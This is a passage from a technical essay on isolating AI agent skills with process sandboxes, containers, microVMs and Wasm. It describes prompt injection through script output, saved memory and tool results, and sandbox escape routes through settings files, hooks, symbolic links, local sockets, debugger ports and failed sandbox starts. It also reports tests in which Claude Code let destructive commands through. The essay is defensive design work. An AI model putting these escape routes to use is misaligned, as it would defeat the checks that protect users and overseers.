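| A settings file | An editor or agent that opens Reports as a project | It runs a command from the file | Accept only one text file |
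| A link to a private file | A backup or sync program that can read all of Ana's files | It copies the private file somewhere less safe | Accept only ordinary files |
| The line the script prints | The model, with the agent's tools | It treats the line as an instruction | Pass on only whether the run succeeded |
| Requests to the broker | The broker, with the calendar token | The skill reads more than one week | Limit the calendar and the dates |

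Most of the risk comes from giving the skill the whole folder when the job produces a single file. If a sync program copies Reports to a folder that Ana shares with other people, the skill can also send data off her computer without any internet access of its own. Docker advises against giving its sandboxes cloud-synced folders because they are slow, and the risk of leaking data is a second reason to avoid them.

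Ana should repeat the audit when she installs a program that reads Reports, because the skill's files could then have new effects even though its permissions would be the same.

### Narrower write access

For the calendar skill, the supervisor can create an empty folder for each run and, when the run ends, copy one file from it into Reports. It should check the file's name, type and size before copying it. Any other files the skill creates are deleted with the folder.

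This doesn't work for a programming skill, which has to edit a project's existing files. Claude Code's sandbox instead protects certain paths inside writable folders, including Claude Code's own settings, skills and hooks, as well as shell startup files, editor settings and parts of Git's configuration. Anthropic explains that a command able to edit these files could grant itself permissions or add a program that Claude Code would run outside the sandbox. Users can't exempt individual paths. OpenAI's *Permissions* shows a similar profile for its Codex agent, which keeps some editor-related settings read-only inside a writable project.

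Like other denylists, these can go out of date, and they can also miss paths created after the sandbox starts. Anthropic offers the software behind Claude Code's sandbox as a separate tool that can confine a whole session. On macOS, the tool checks protected paths at each write. On Linux, it builds the list of protected paths once at launch, so the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent creates or downloads later. Anthropic therefore recommends reviewing the writable folders after an unattended run.

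### Mount modes and symbolic links

Cowork's read-only folder mode suits a skill's inputs and stops the skill from planting anything there. The no-delete mode prevents some accidents, but a program that can write to a file can usually also empty it. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined, harmful writes were slightly more common than deletions (44% against 39%). Some of those writes emptied files or replaced source code with placeholders.

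Docker's clone mode avoids both kinds of damage to the host's repository by mounting it read-only and having the agent work on a private copy inside the sandbox.

A symbolic link is a file that redirects programs to another path, and it can defeat a check on file paths. Suppose the skill creates a link in Reports that points to Ana's SSH key. The link is inside Reports, so a program that checks only the link's path would approve it and then open the key. Anthropic warns that the program must resolve the link before it validates the path.

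Even then, the skill might change the link after the supervisor checks it but before it reads the file. It is safer for the supervisor to open the file once, check which file the system opened, and read from that open file. Landlock's rules for the script don't help because they don't apply to the supervisor, which could follow the link with Ana's rights when it copies the output. For the calendar skill, the supervisor can refuse links.

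### Restricting the readers and local services

If a program has to use files that the skill can change, the program can run under the same restrictions as the skill. This is hard in Claude Code because the built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Hooks and local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access. The agent's file tools follow separate permission rules, so blocking a path for shell commands doesn't stop the agent from reading it with a file tool.

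Running the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine puts all of these behind one boundary. The protection ends if Ana later opens the same project outside that boundary, because a settings file written inside it can then take effect without restrictions. Cohen and colleagues also recommend recording whether the user, the agent or a downloaded project created each file, so that an editor could ask before running anything from a file the agent wrote.

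Local services need the same attention because they act on behalf of their callers. The Docker daemon is the clearest case because access to its socket effectively gives a program control of the host. Docker commands don't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so users have to run them outside it, with full access. Docker Sandboxes instead gives each microVM its own Docker daemon, which the agent can use without reaching the host's.

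Blocking the network doesn't necessarily block local services. Many of them listen on a Unix socket, which appears as a file and carries messages between programs on the same computer. According to a patch on the Linux-security-module mailing list, Landlock can restrict connections to these files only from version 9 of its interface. Sandlock accepts kernels with version 6, where it can't rely on Landlock for this. In Claude Code on Linux, blocking Unix sockets depends on an optional seccomp filter.

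On macOS, one Claude Code setting lets sandboxed commands reach a development server on the same machine, but it opens every other local port too. A skill could then run code outside the sandbox through a debugger that accepts connections without a password. The calendar skill's policy avoids this by allowing only the broker's port.

### Holding writes for review

The Sandlock policy shown earlier lets the calendar script write directly to Reports. If the launcher also sets Reports as the working directory, Sandlock captures the script's changes in a separate folder. When the script opens a file, the supervisor checks that folder first and then Reports, so the script reads its own changes while Reports stays unchanged.

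After the run, Sandlock can merge the changes into Reports (COMMIT), discard them (ABORT) or leave them where they are for inspection (KEEP). According to the README on docs.rs, Sandlock by default commits the changes when the program succeeds and discards them after an error. This protects Reports from a script that crashes halfway, but a malicious script can finish normally and have its changes merged.

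A dry run lists the changes and then discards them. For the calendar skill, the list might look like this:

```
A  week-2026-12-07.md
M  budget.xlsx
```

The first line shows the new summary. The second shows that the script also modified a spreadsheet, which its task did not require. A supervisor could catch this without asking Ana by rejecting any run that does more than add one file with the expected name.

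To save the summary after a dry run, Ana would have to run the script again, and it might behave differently the second time. KEEP is safer because the supervisor can inspect the captured files and then copy those same files into Reports.

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, holds an agent's writes across the whole disk and lets only the user commit them. It also shows the agent what each command changed and lets it return to an earlier state. The researchers tested YoloFS with 11 routine-looking commands that had hidden destructive effects, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 cases and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8.

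In the other three, Claude accepted the changes because they looked like part of the job. For example, Claude took it as normal when one deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The user still had to approve the changes, but might have accepted them too. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes would be harder to spot in a larger, real project.

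Sandlock can't hold or undo network requests. Wang and Zheng suggest buffering them until the user accepts the run, but have not built this. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds outgoing messages as well as file changes until it has checked the whole task. The system also tracks which earlier results each action depends on. In the paper's example, an agent reads a log containing a key, summarises it and prepares a message to a team channel. Each step looks reasonable, but the system can detect that the message derives from the log.

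Cordon stopped violations in all 45 risky workflows the researchers tried, while their adaptations of existing defence strategies stopped them in 14. The result therefore doesn't show how well any particular product would have done. Cordon can't take back a message after releasing it. Some requests also can't wait, such as when the calendar skill needs the week's events before it can write a summary.

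### Pipelines with different rights

The calendar skill could also run as a Sandlock pipeline, with one stage to fetch the events and another to write the summary. In Sandlock's Python interface, that could look like this:

```python
base = ["/usr", "/lib", "/lib64", "/home/ana/skills/calendar"]
fetch = Sandbox(fs_readable=base, clean_env=True,
                net_allow=["127.0.0.1:8750"])
write = Sandbox(fs_readable=base, clean_env=True,
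                fs_writable=["/home/ana/Reports"])

(fetch.cmd(["python3", "/home/ana/skills/calendar/fetch.py"])
 | write.cmd(["python3", "/home/ana/skills/calendar/summarise.py"])).run()
```

The `fetch` stage can call the broker but can't write files. The `write` stage can save the summary but has no network access. If a stranger uses an event title to exploit a bug in the summarising code, they can't use that stage to request more of Ana's appointments.

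The split protects less against a malicious author, who controls both scripts and can make the first send any text for the second to save. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock limits what each stage can do but not what passes through the pipe. Sandlock also can't check whether the developer has divided the job sensibly. The harness could strengthen the design by supplying the second stage and accepting only dates, times and titles from the first.

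Neither held writes nor a pipeline can detect harmful content in a permitted file or field. A summary containing a prompt injection is still one new text file with the expected name, and a title field can hold an instruction instead of a title. A person or program must check the text itself, or the program that reads it must have too little authority to do much damage.

### Tool servers outside Cowork's virtual machine

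Anthropic runs local MCP servers outside Cowork's virtual machine, so an audit has to include them. It does this partly because of the practical problems described earlier, such as servers that broke after updates. It also argues that a locally installed tool is easier to trust than a remote one, because an administrator can read its code and pin its version, while a remote service can change after approval.

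This arrangement requires trust in the server's author and in whoever decides to install it. The server must also handle its callers safely. A skill's output could lead the agent to send a harmful query to a database server, which would then run it with its own permissions. An administrator who reads the server's code might not find this problem, since the server may be working as designed.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that Cowork sessions now run in the cloud by default, with local sessions still available for existing desktop deployments. A cloud session can still use local MCP servers through the desktop app, which Anthropic says must be open. These servers still run on Ana's computer, so moving the agent to the cloud doesn't contain them.

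Companies can turn off local MCP servers on the devices they manage, and a second setting blocks desktop extensions. Someone like Ana, who manages her own computer, has to make these decisions herself and may not realise that a plugin includes a local server.

Not every server that runs outside the virtual machine needs the user's full access. Anthropic's standalone sandbox tool can also confine an MCP server on the host, and Wang and Zheng suggest that a server could run each tool call in its own Sandlock process. A database server could then reach its database without being able to read Ana's SSH keys.

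### Saved memory and returning output

Agents increasingly keep information between conversations, in memory features, project instruction files and the saved state of scheduled tasks. Anthropic warns that a prompt injection stored in any of these returns each time the agent loads it. Deleting the skill that planted the injection doesn't remove it.

Repeated exposure to injected instructions matters even if a model usually resists them. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt. Injected text in a memory file can't adapt, but the model reads it again in every session, perhaps with different tools available.

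An audit should therefore treat memory as a settings file that the model reads. The runner should have no write access to it. A skill could still reach memory indirectly, because the agent may read the skill's output and save part of it as a fact about Ana. The harness can record where each memory came from and hold back any that derive from a skill until Ana approves them. She should also be able to delete all memories that came from a given skill. Anthropic expects agents will increasingly need to scan saved context for injections at startup.

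A tool's output can also influence the model during the same conversation. Claude Code and Cowork can use a small, fast model to inspect that output before the main model sees it. Anthropic concedes that this adds delay and misses some attacks, but prefers it to searching logs afterwards.

Another option is to let a separate model instance read the untrusted text and return only structured facts to the main agent. Anthropic warns that this can backfire if the main agent trusts the result more because it came from another part of the same system. A free-text field can still carry an injection.

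For the calendar skill, the harness can avoid most of this problem. After the run, it only has to report whether the summary is ready, so it can discard the line the script printed and write its own message to the model based on the exit status. If Ana later asks about her week, the agent can read the summary in a fresh context with no email tool and no way to save memories.

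## What isolation costs, and how the options compare

A sandbox takes up memory and can add delay when it starts, while the program runs, and whenever a message crosses its boundary. Ana's calendar skill runs once each morning, so she would hardly notice an extra second of startup time. But a programming skill may run dozens of short commands in a few minutes, and an extra second for each would make the agent tedious to use.

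### Starting the sandbox

Wang and Zheng timed Sandlock, their process sandbox, on a six-core AMD PC with 8 GB of memory, running Linux 6.18. They ran `echo`, a command that only prints its input, and took the median of 20 runs after a warm-up. The command took about 6 milliseconds (ms) in Sandlock, around 5 ms more than without a sandbox. In Docker, running as root, it took about 260 ms, roughly 44 times as long as in Sandlock.

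Wang and Zheng also list approximate start-up times of 30 ms for bubblewrap, 100 ms for Firecracker, 200 ms for gVisor and 300 ms for rootless Docker. These figures come from a feature comparison that doesn't describe a test, so they are much weaker evidence than the Sandlock measurement. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system that gives each agent job its own Firecracker microVM, puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, so 100 ms is probably at the fast end.

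Loading a skill's packages can take far longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed a container that needed three large Python packages and had none of its image stored on the machine. The container took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages. With the packages already on disk, importing just one still took between 1.0 and 7.3 seconds, depending on the package and whether Python had compiled it in advance.

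A snapshot avoids most of this delay. The harness starts a sandbox, imports the packages, saves the contents of its memory, and later restores a fresh copy for each run. Sivaraman and colleagues restored 50 snapshots of different sizes and found that the time in seconds was about

0.32 + 0.0031 × size in megabytes

A 32-megabyte snapshot would take about 0.42 seconds. Each run gets a clean copy, but the harness has to save the snapshot before any secrets or user data enter the sandbox. Otherwise, every later run will start with them.

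Wasm modules can start faster than containers. In *Kirin*, Bauer, Werner and Borges (2026) compiled the same small web service for Wasm and for Docker. A new Wasm service was ready after 85 ms on average, compared with 339 ms for Docker. Both figures include the time the test program took to launch each service.

Wasm loses some of this advantage if the runtime must compile the module at every start. In a comparison with Firecracker, *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) reports that Wasmtime started simple functions fastest, but that its start-up time depended more on code complexity. Compiling once at installation, as IronClaw did, avoids this delay at each start. Wasmtime can also reserve memory for instances in advance and delay copying a module's initial data until the module changes it. Fastly's *Lucet performance and lifecycle* reports that an earlier runtime created an instance in under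 50 microseconds, which suggests that little of the 85 ms is inherent to Wasm.

### What start-up adds to a task

If the agent starts a new sandbox for every call and waits for it each time, then

extra time share = calls × start-up cost ÷ task time

Suppose an agent makes 30 calls in a task that would otherwise take 85.7 seconds.

| Sandbox | Start-up cost | Basis | Added by 30 calls | Extra time share |
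|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | Measured | 0.18 s | 0.2% |
| Bubblewrap | 30 ms | Listed without a test | 0.9 s | 1.1% |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | Listed without a test | 3 s | 3.5% |
| gVisor | 200 ms | Listed without a test | 6 s | 7.0% |
| Rootless Docker | 300 ms | Listed without a test | 9 s | 10.5% |

The task time is an average from a test of OpenClaw on a small Arm board, the Sandlock figure comes from an AMD PC, and the 30 calls are an assumption. The results therefore show which overheads are likely to matter but can't be used to predict the delay on a particular computer.

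Keeping one container open for the whole task means it starts only once, which reduces Docker's share from 10.5% to about 0.4%. In *VLM-in-Sandbox*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an agent one container for each of 1,260 visual questions. Creating, starting and removing the container took 0.82 seconds per question, or 2.0% of the average 40.1 seconds.

Skills that share a container can read or change one another's data. Running each skill in its own container prevents this but requires a few more container starts.

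A harness can also hide the delay by preparing a sandbox while the model is still generating its answer. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing system that predicts from the model's partial output when it will need one. To shorten the delay, Sandlock can initialise a program once and then make a separately confined copy for each job, which takes about half a millisecond. The copies start with the same data, but later changes in one don't affect the others.

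### Slowdown while the program runs

Once a program has started, a process sandbox may barely slow it down. Wang and Zheng tested Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, with 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients. With Sandlock, Redis handled about 75,200 write requests per second, compared with 75,500 without a sandbox, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Docker reached about 76% of the unsandboxed speed. Redis handles many small network requests, so the result doesn't mean a calculation would run 24% slower in Docker.

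System calls can be faster in a virtual machine than in a container because the virtual machine's own kernel handles them. Wu and colleagues, who developed the ParaCell container runtime, measured 96 nanoseconds for a simple system call in a container with its own virtual machine and 404 nanoseconds in an ordinary container. Most of the difference came from protections against processor side channels, which they had enabled in the host kernel for ordinary containers.

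The advantage can disappear on a rented cloud server that is itself a virtual machine, because some operations then also have to go through the cloud provider's hypervisor. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which this nesting cut the throughput of I/O-heavy programs by up to a factor of 4.3. gVisor can run there without hardware virtualization, but it then has to pass each system call between processes.

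Wasm's speed depends heavily on the program:

- **Numerical routines.** *Accelerating QUIC Encryption in WebAssembly Using WASM-SIMD* (2026) cites a study in which fast runtimes came within 20% of native speed (the speed of code compiled directly for the processor) on x86-64, and within 35% on Arm.
- **Web services.** In the tests by Bauer and colleagues, response times were 60% shorter than Docker's for a minimal service, but 67% longer for a physics simulation and 255% longer for matrix multiplication.
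- **Databases.** *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) reports 48–51% of native speed for inserting records in bulk and for looking up single records, and 68% for reading a whole table.
- **Cryptography.** *TrustMee* (2026) reports that components for checking signed hardware reports took 2.7 to 3.67 times as long as native versions in Wasmtime 41.

Memory access explains the database results. Reading memory in order was as fast in Wasm as in native code, but non-sequential access to a large data set took roughly 13 times as long on average.

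The choice of library can affect speed more than the sandbox does. Two of the *TrustMee* components were slightly faster in Wasm than the native code they replaced, because they used a better library.

The minimal web service is closest to the calendar skill, which mostly waits for a reply and formats text. Bauer and colleagues created a fresh Wasm instance for every request, and it still outperformed a Docker container that kept running. For such a tool, Wasm can provide a clean start without the usual delay if the tool's author compiles it directly to Wasm. A Python version would need an interpreter inside the sandbox, which would slow it down further.

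### Messages across the boundary

Sandlock adds a delay when its supervisor has to approve network traffic. In a test with 256-byte messages between two sandboxed programs, the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. Policies that restrict only ports avoid this delay because the kernel enforces them without the supervisor. Over a thousand round trips, the delay would add only 35 ms, while a single call to a model takes between 100 ms and 10 seconds.

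The amount of data can matter more than the number of messages. Airlock, which puts the agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines, was slightly faster than its baseline for 64-byte messages, but for 256-kilobyte messages the round trip took 375 microseconds, compared with 172 for the baseline. Larger transfers can also slow down a Wasm host function, because the host may have to copy the data into the module's memory. A skill should therefore fetch a week of events in one request rather than one at a time, but avoid sending large files back and forth.

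### Why a 33% slowdown became 7%

Abdollahi and colleagues measured Airlock's overhead on whole tasks. They ran OpenClaw with GPT-6.1 Sol on each of 12 tasks six times with Airlock and six times with ordinary OpenShell.

| Average per task | OpenShell | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the model | 65.9 s | 65.2 s | −1% |
| Remote tools, such as web search | 4.3 s | 5.5 s | +28% |
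| Local system time | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Total | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |

Local system time covers commands, file access and OpenClaw's own processing. It made up only 18% of the total, so slowing it by 33% lengthened the whole task by about 6%. Remote tools accounted for most of the remaining slowdown, although a web search can take longer for reasons unrelated to the sandbox. The agent spent 77% of the time waiting for the model, which Airlock doesn't affect.

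The model's behaviour also varied between runs. In disk-heavy tasks, local system time rose by 8%, but total time fell by 4% because the agent happened to take fewer steps. Local time per step, which rose by 28%, is therefore a better measure of Airlock's overhead than total time.

The 7% slowdown is only part of the overhead of sandboxing an agent. Ordinary OpenShell already ran in a sandbox inside one confidential virtual machine, so the test measured the effect of moving the supervisor into a second one. Airlock's agent also had only two processor cores and 2 GB of memory, because the supervisor took the third core and another gigabyte. That may explain part of the slowdown.

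The same calculation gives different results for other agents. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that running code took less than 4% of the total time on tasks such as mathematics and chemistry. Slowing that code by 33% would add about 1% to the total time. Wu and colleagues use an estimate of 40% for tool execution, so the same slowdown would add 13%. Faster models will make the slowdown from isolation more noticeable, because local work will take up a larger share of each task.

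### Memory

In tests by Cheng and colleagues, each container used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak. Running 512 at once took about 100 GB, or 5% of the memory on a large server. On a laptop with 8 GB, 30 idle containers would use 1.5 GB, nearly a fifth of its memory. A harness that gives each skill its own container should therefore start them only when needed.

Skills take up less disk space if they share an image. Cheng and colleagues used one 1.1 GB image for every task, whereas a separate image for each task can take up terabytes across a large collection. Wasm programs are much smaller than container images. *Roadrunner* (2025) reports 3.19 MB for its Wasm programs and about 77 MB for the equivalent Docker images.

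Virtual machines often waste memory because the host assigns it in large blocks. Wu and colleagues tracked Claude Code as it fixed software bugs and found that 2-megabyte blocks used 23.3% more memory on average than 4-kilobyte ones. Small blocks reduce the waste but make the machine slower, since the host has to assign memory more often. ParaCell avoids most of this trade-off by having the container's kernel report to the host which memory it needs. On a benchmark of agent skills, it used only 0.2% more memory than the programs needed, compared with 35.8% for an existing method of reclaiming memory from virtual machines.

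A sandbox that stays open also holds its memory while the agent waits for the model. Li and colleagues calculated that sandbox processor time and memory made up 16.4% of the cost of running an agent with GPT-6 Sol, and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna. Cloud providers can save money by promising more memory and processor time than a server has, since agents rarely need it all at once. But when several agents are busy at the same time, their programs slow down, and an agent timing its own code may draw the wrong conclusion.

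### Costs that benchmarks leave out

A sandbox with a complete Linux kernel may still not run a developer's usual tools. *SideKernel* (2026) compares five microVM sandboxes for programming agents on macOS. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel passed 19 of 23 tests of what an agent can do inside the sandbox, while the other three passed 12. Rewriting skills for Wasm is harder still, especially skills that start other programs.

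Many agents also need packages that nobody could have installed in advance. In 30.8% of the 6,833 sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent imported new packages after its first step. In a sandbox without network access, the agent couldn't download any that were missing. Allowing access to a package registry solves this but lets more code from strangers into the sandbox.

**Failed starts.** Yang and colleagues started 1,260 containers without a failure. If failures were random, this would suggest a rate below about 0.25%, but only on their machines. Desktop computers vary much more, and a failed virtual machine made early versions of Cowork unusable. When a sandbox fails to start, the harness should be able to report the problem and try again. It shouldn't run the skill without a sandbox, because a malicious skill might then escape by making the start fail.

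**Maintenance.** Operators of microVMs have to update the guest kernel as well as the host's kernel and the virtual machine monitor. When a package has a security flaw, they have to rebuild the container images and snapshots that include it. The maintainers of a harness that supports several kinds of sandbox have to follow the security notices for all of them.

**Monitoring.** As Anthropic found with Cowork, a virtual machine hides activity from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which companies use to monitor employees' computers for signs of an attack. The whole virtual machine appears as one process, so the software can't distinguish an agent editing a report from one running malware. Process sandboxes and ordinary containers are easier to monitor because their programs run on the host's kernel. With gVisor or Wasm, EDR software can detect the runtime's requests to the host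 but not everything the skill does inside the sandbox.

A supervisor can replace part of this view by recording every file and network request that crosses the boundary. If administrators can retrieve the logs only afterwards, as with Cowork, it may be too late to stop an attack. Some companies also have to prove that they monitor every device. Anthropic advises developers of similar products to discuss this with customers early.

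Stronger logging also slows tasks. With Airlock's external log switched on, each new encrypted connection waited an average of 259 ms for confirmation that the log had recorded it. This added 3.8 seconds per task, mostly because the agent opened new connections to the model.

### Choosing a sandbox

The start-up figures below are approximate and come from different tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

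| Option | What must be trusted | Cost | Compatibility | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Host kernel, launcher, any supervisor of system calls | 6–30 ms to start, little slowdown afterwards | Most programs, once they can access the folders they need | Frequent short commands from a known author |
| Container | Host kernel, runtime, daemon | About 0.3 s to start, much longer to download an image; about 50 MB when idle | Most Linux programs | Reviewed skills that need many packages |
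| gVisor | Sentry, Gofer, launcher, host kernel | About 0.2 s to start, slower system calls | Many Linux programs, but some features are missing | Strangers' skills on machines without hardware virtualization |
| MicroVM | Host kernel with KVM, monitor, jailer | 0.1 s or more to start, extra memory, hidden from the host's security software | Most Linux programs, though desktop products vary | Strangers' programs, package installation, whole agents |
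| Wasm | Runtime and its compiler, host functions, host kernel | Under 0.1 s to start; heavy computation often takes 1.2 to 4 times as long | Only programs compiled for Wasm | Small tools that transform data or call one service |

Suppose Ana's company has written and reviewed a skill that tidies tables in documents, and her agent calls it 30 times while editing a report. The main risk is a bug that damages other files. A process sandbox that can access only the report prevents this and adds about 0.2 seconds in total, so a microVM would be hard to justify.

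The calendar skill comes from a public registry and handles private data, but it runs only once a day. A process sandbox with a credential broker would block the simple file theft common on ClawHub. Because the skill runs so rarely, Ana can also accept the extra startup time of a sandbox that protects against attacks on the kernel. If the skill's author offers a Wasm version, the harness can run it in its own restricted process. Otherwise, the harness can use a microVM, or gVisor where hardware virtualization isn't available. Either would add well under a second each morning if the image is already on her computer.

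A third skill downloads open-source projects, installs their packages and runs their tests. Each project can bring in code from hundreds of strangers, and the skill needs a shell and native programs, which rules out Wasm. It should run in a microVM without any of Ana's credentials. The harness can keep the microVM running for all the commands on one project, so that start-up adds little time, and delete it before the skill begins another.
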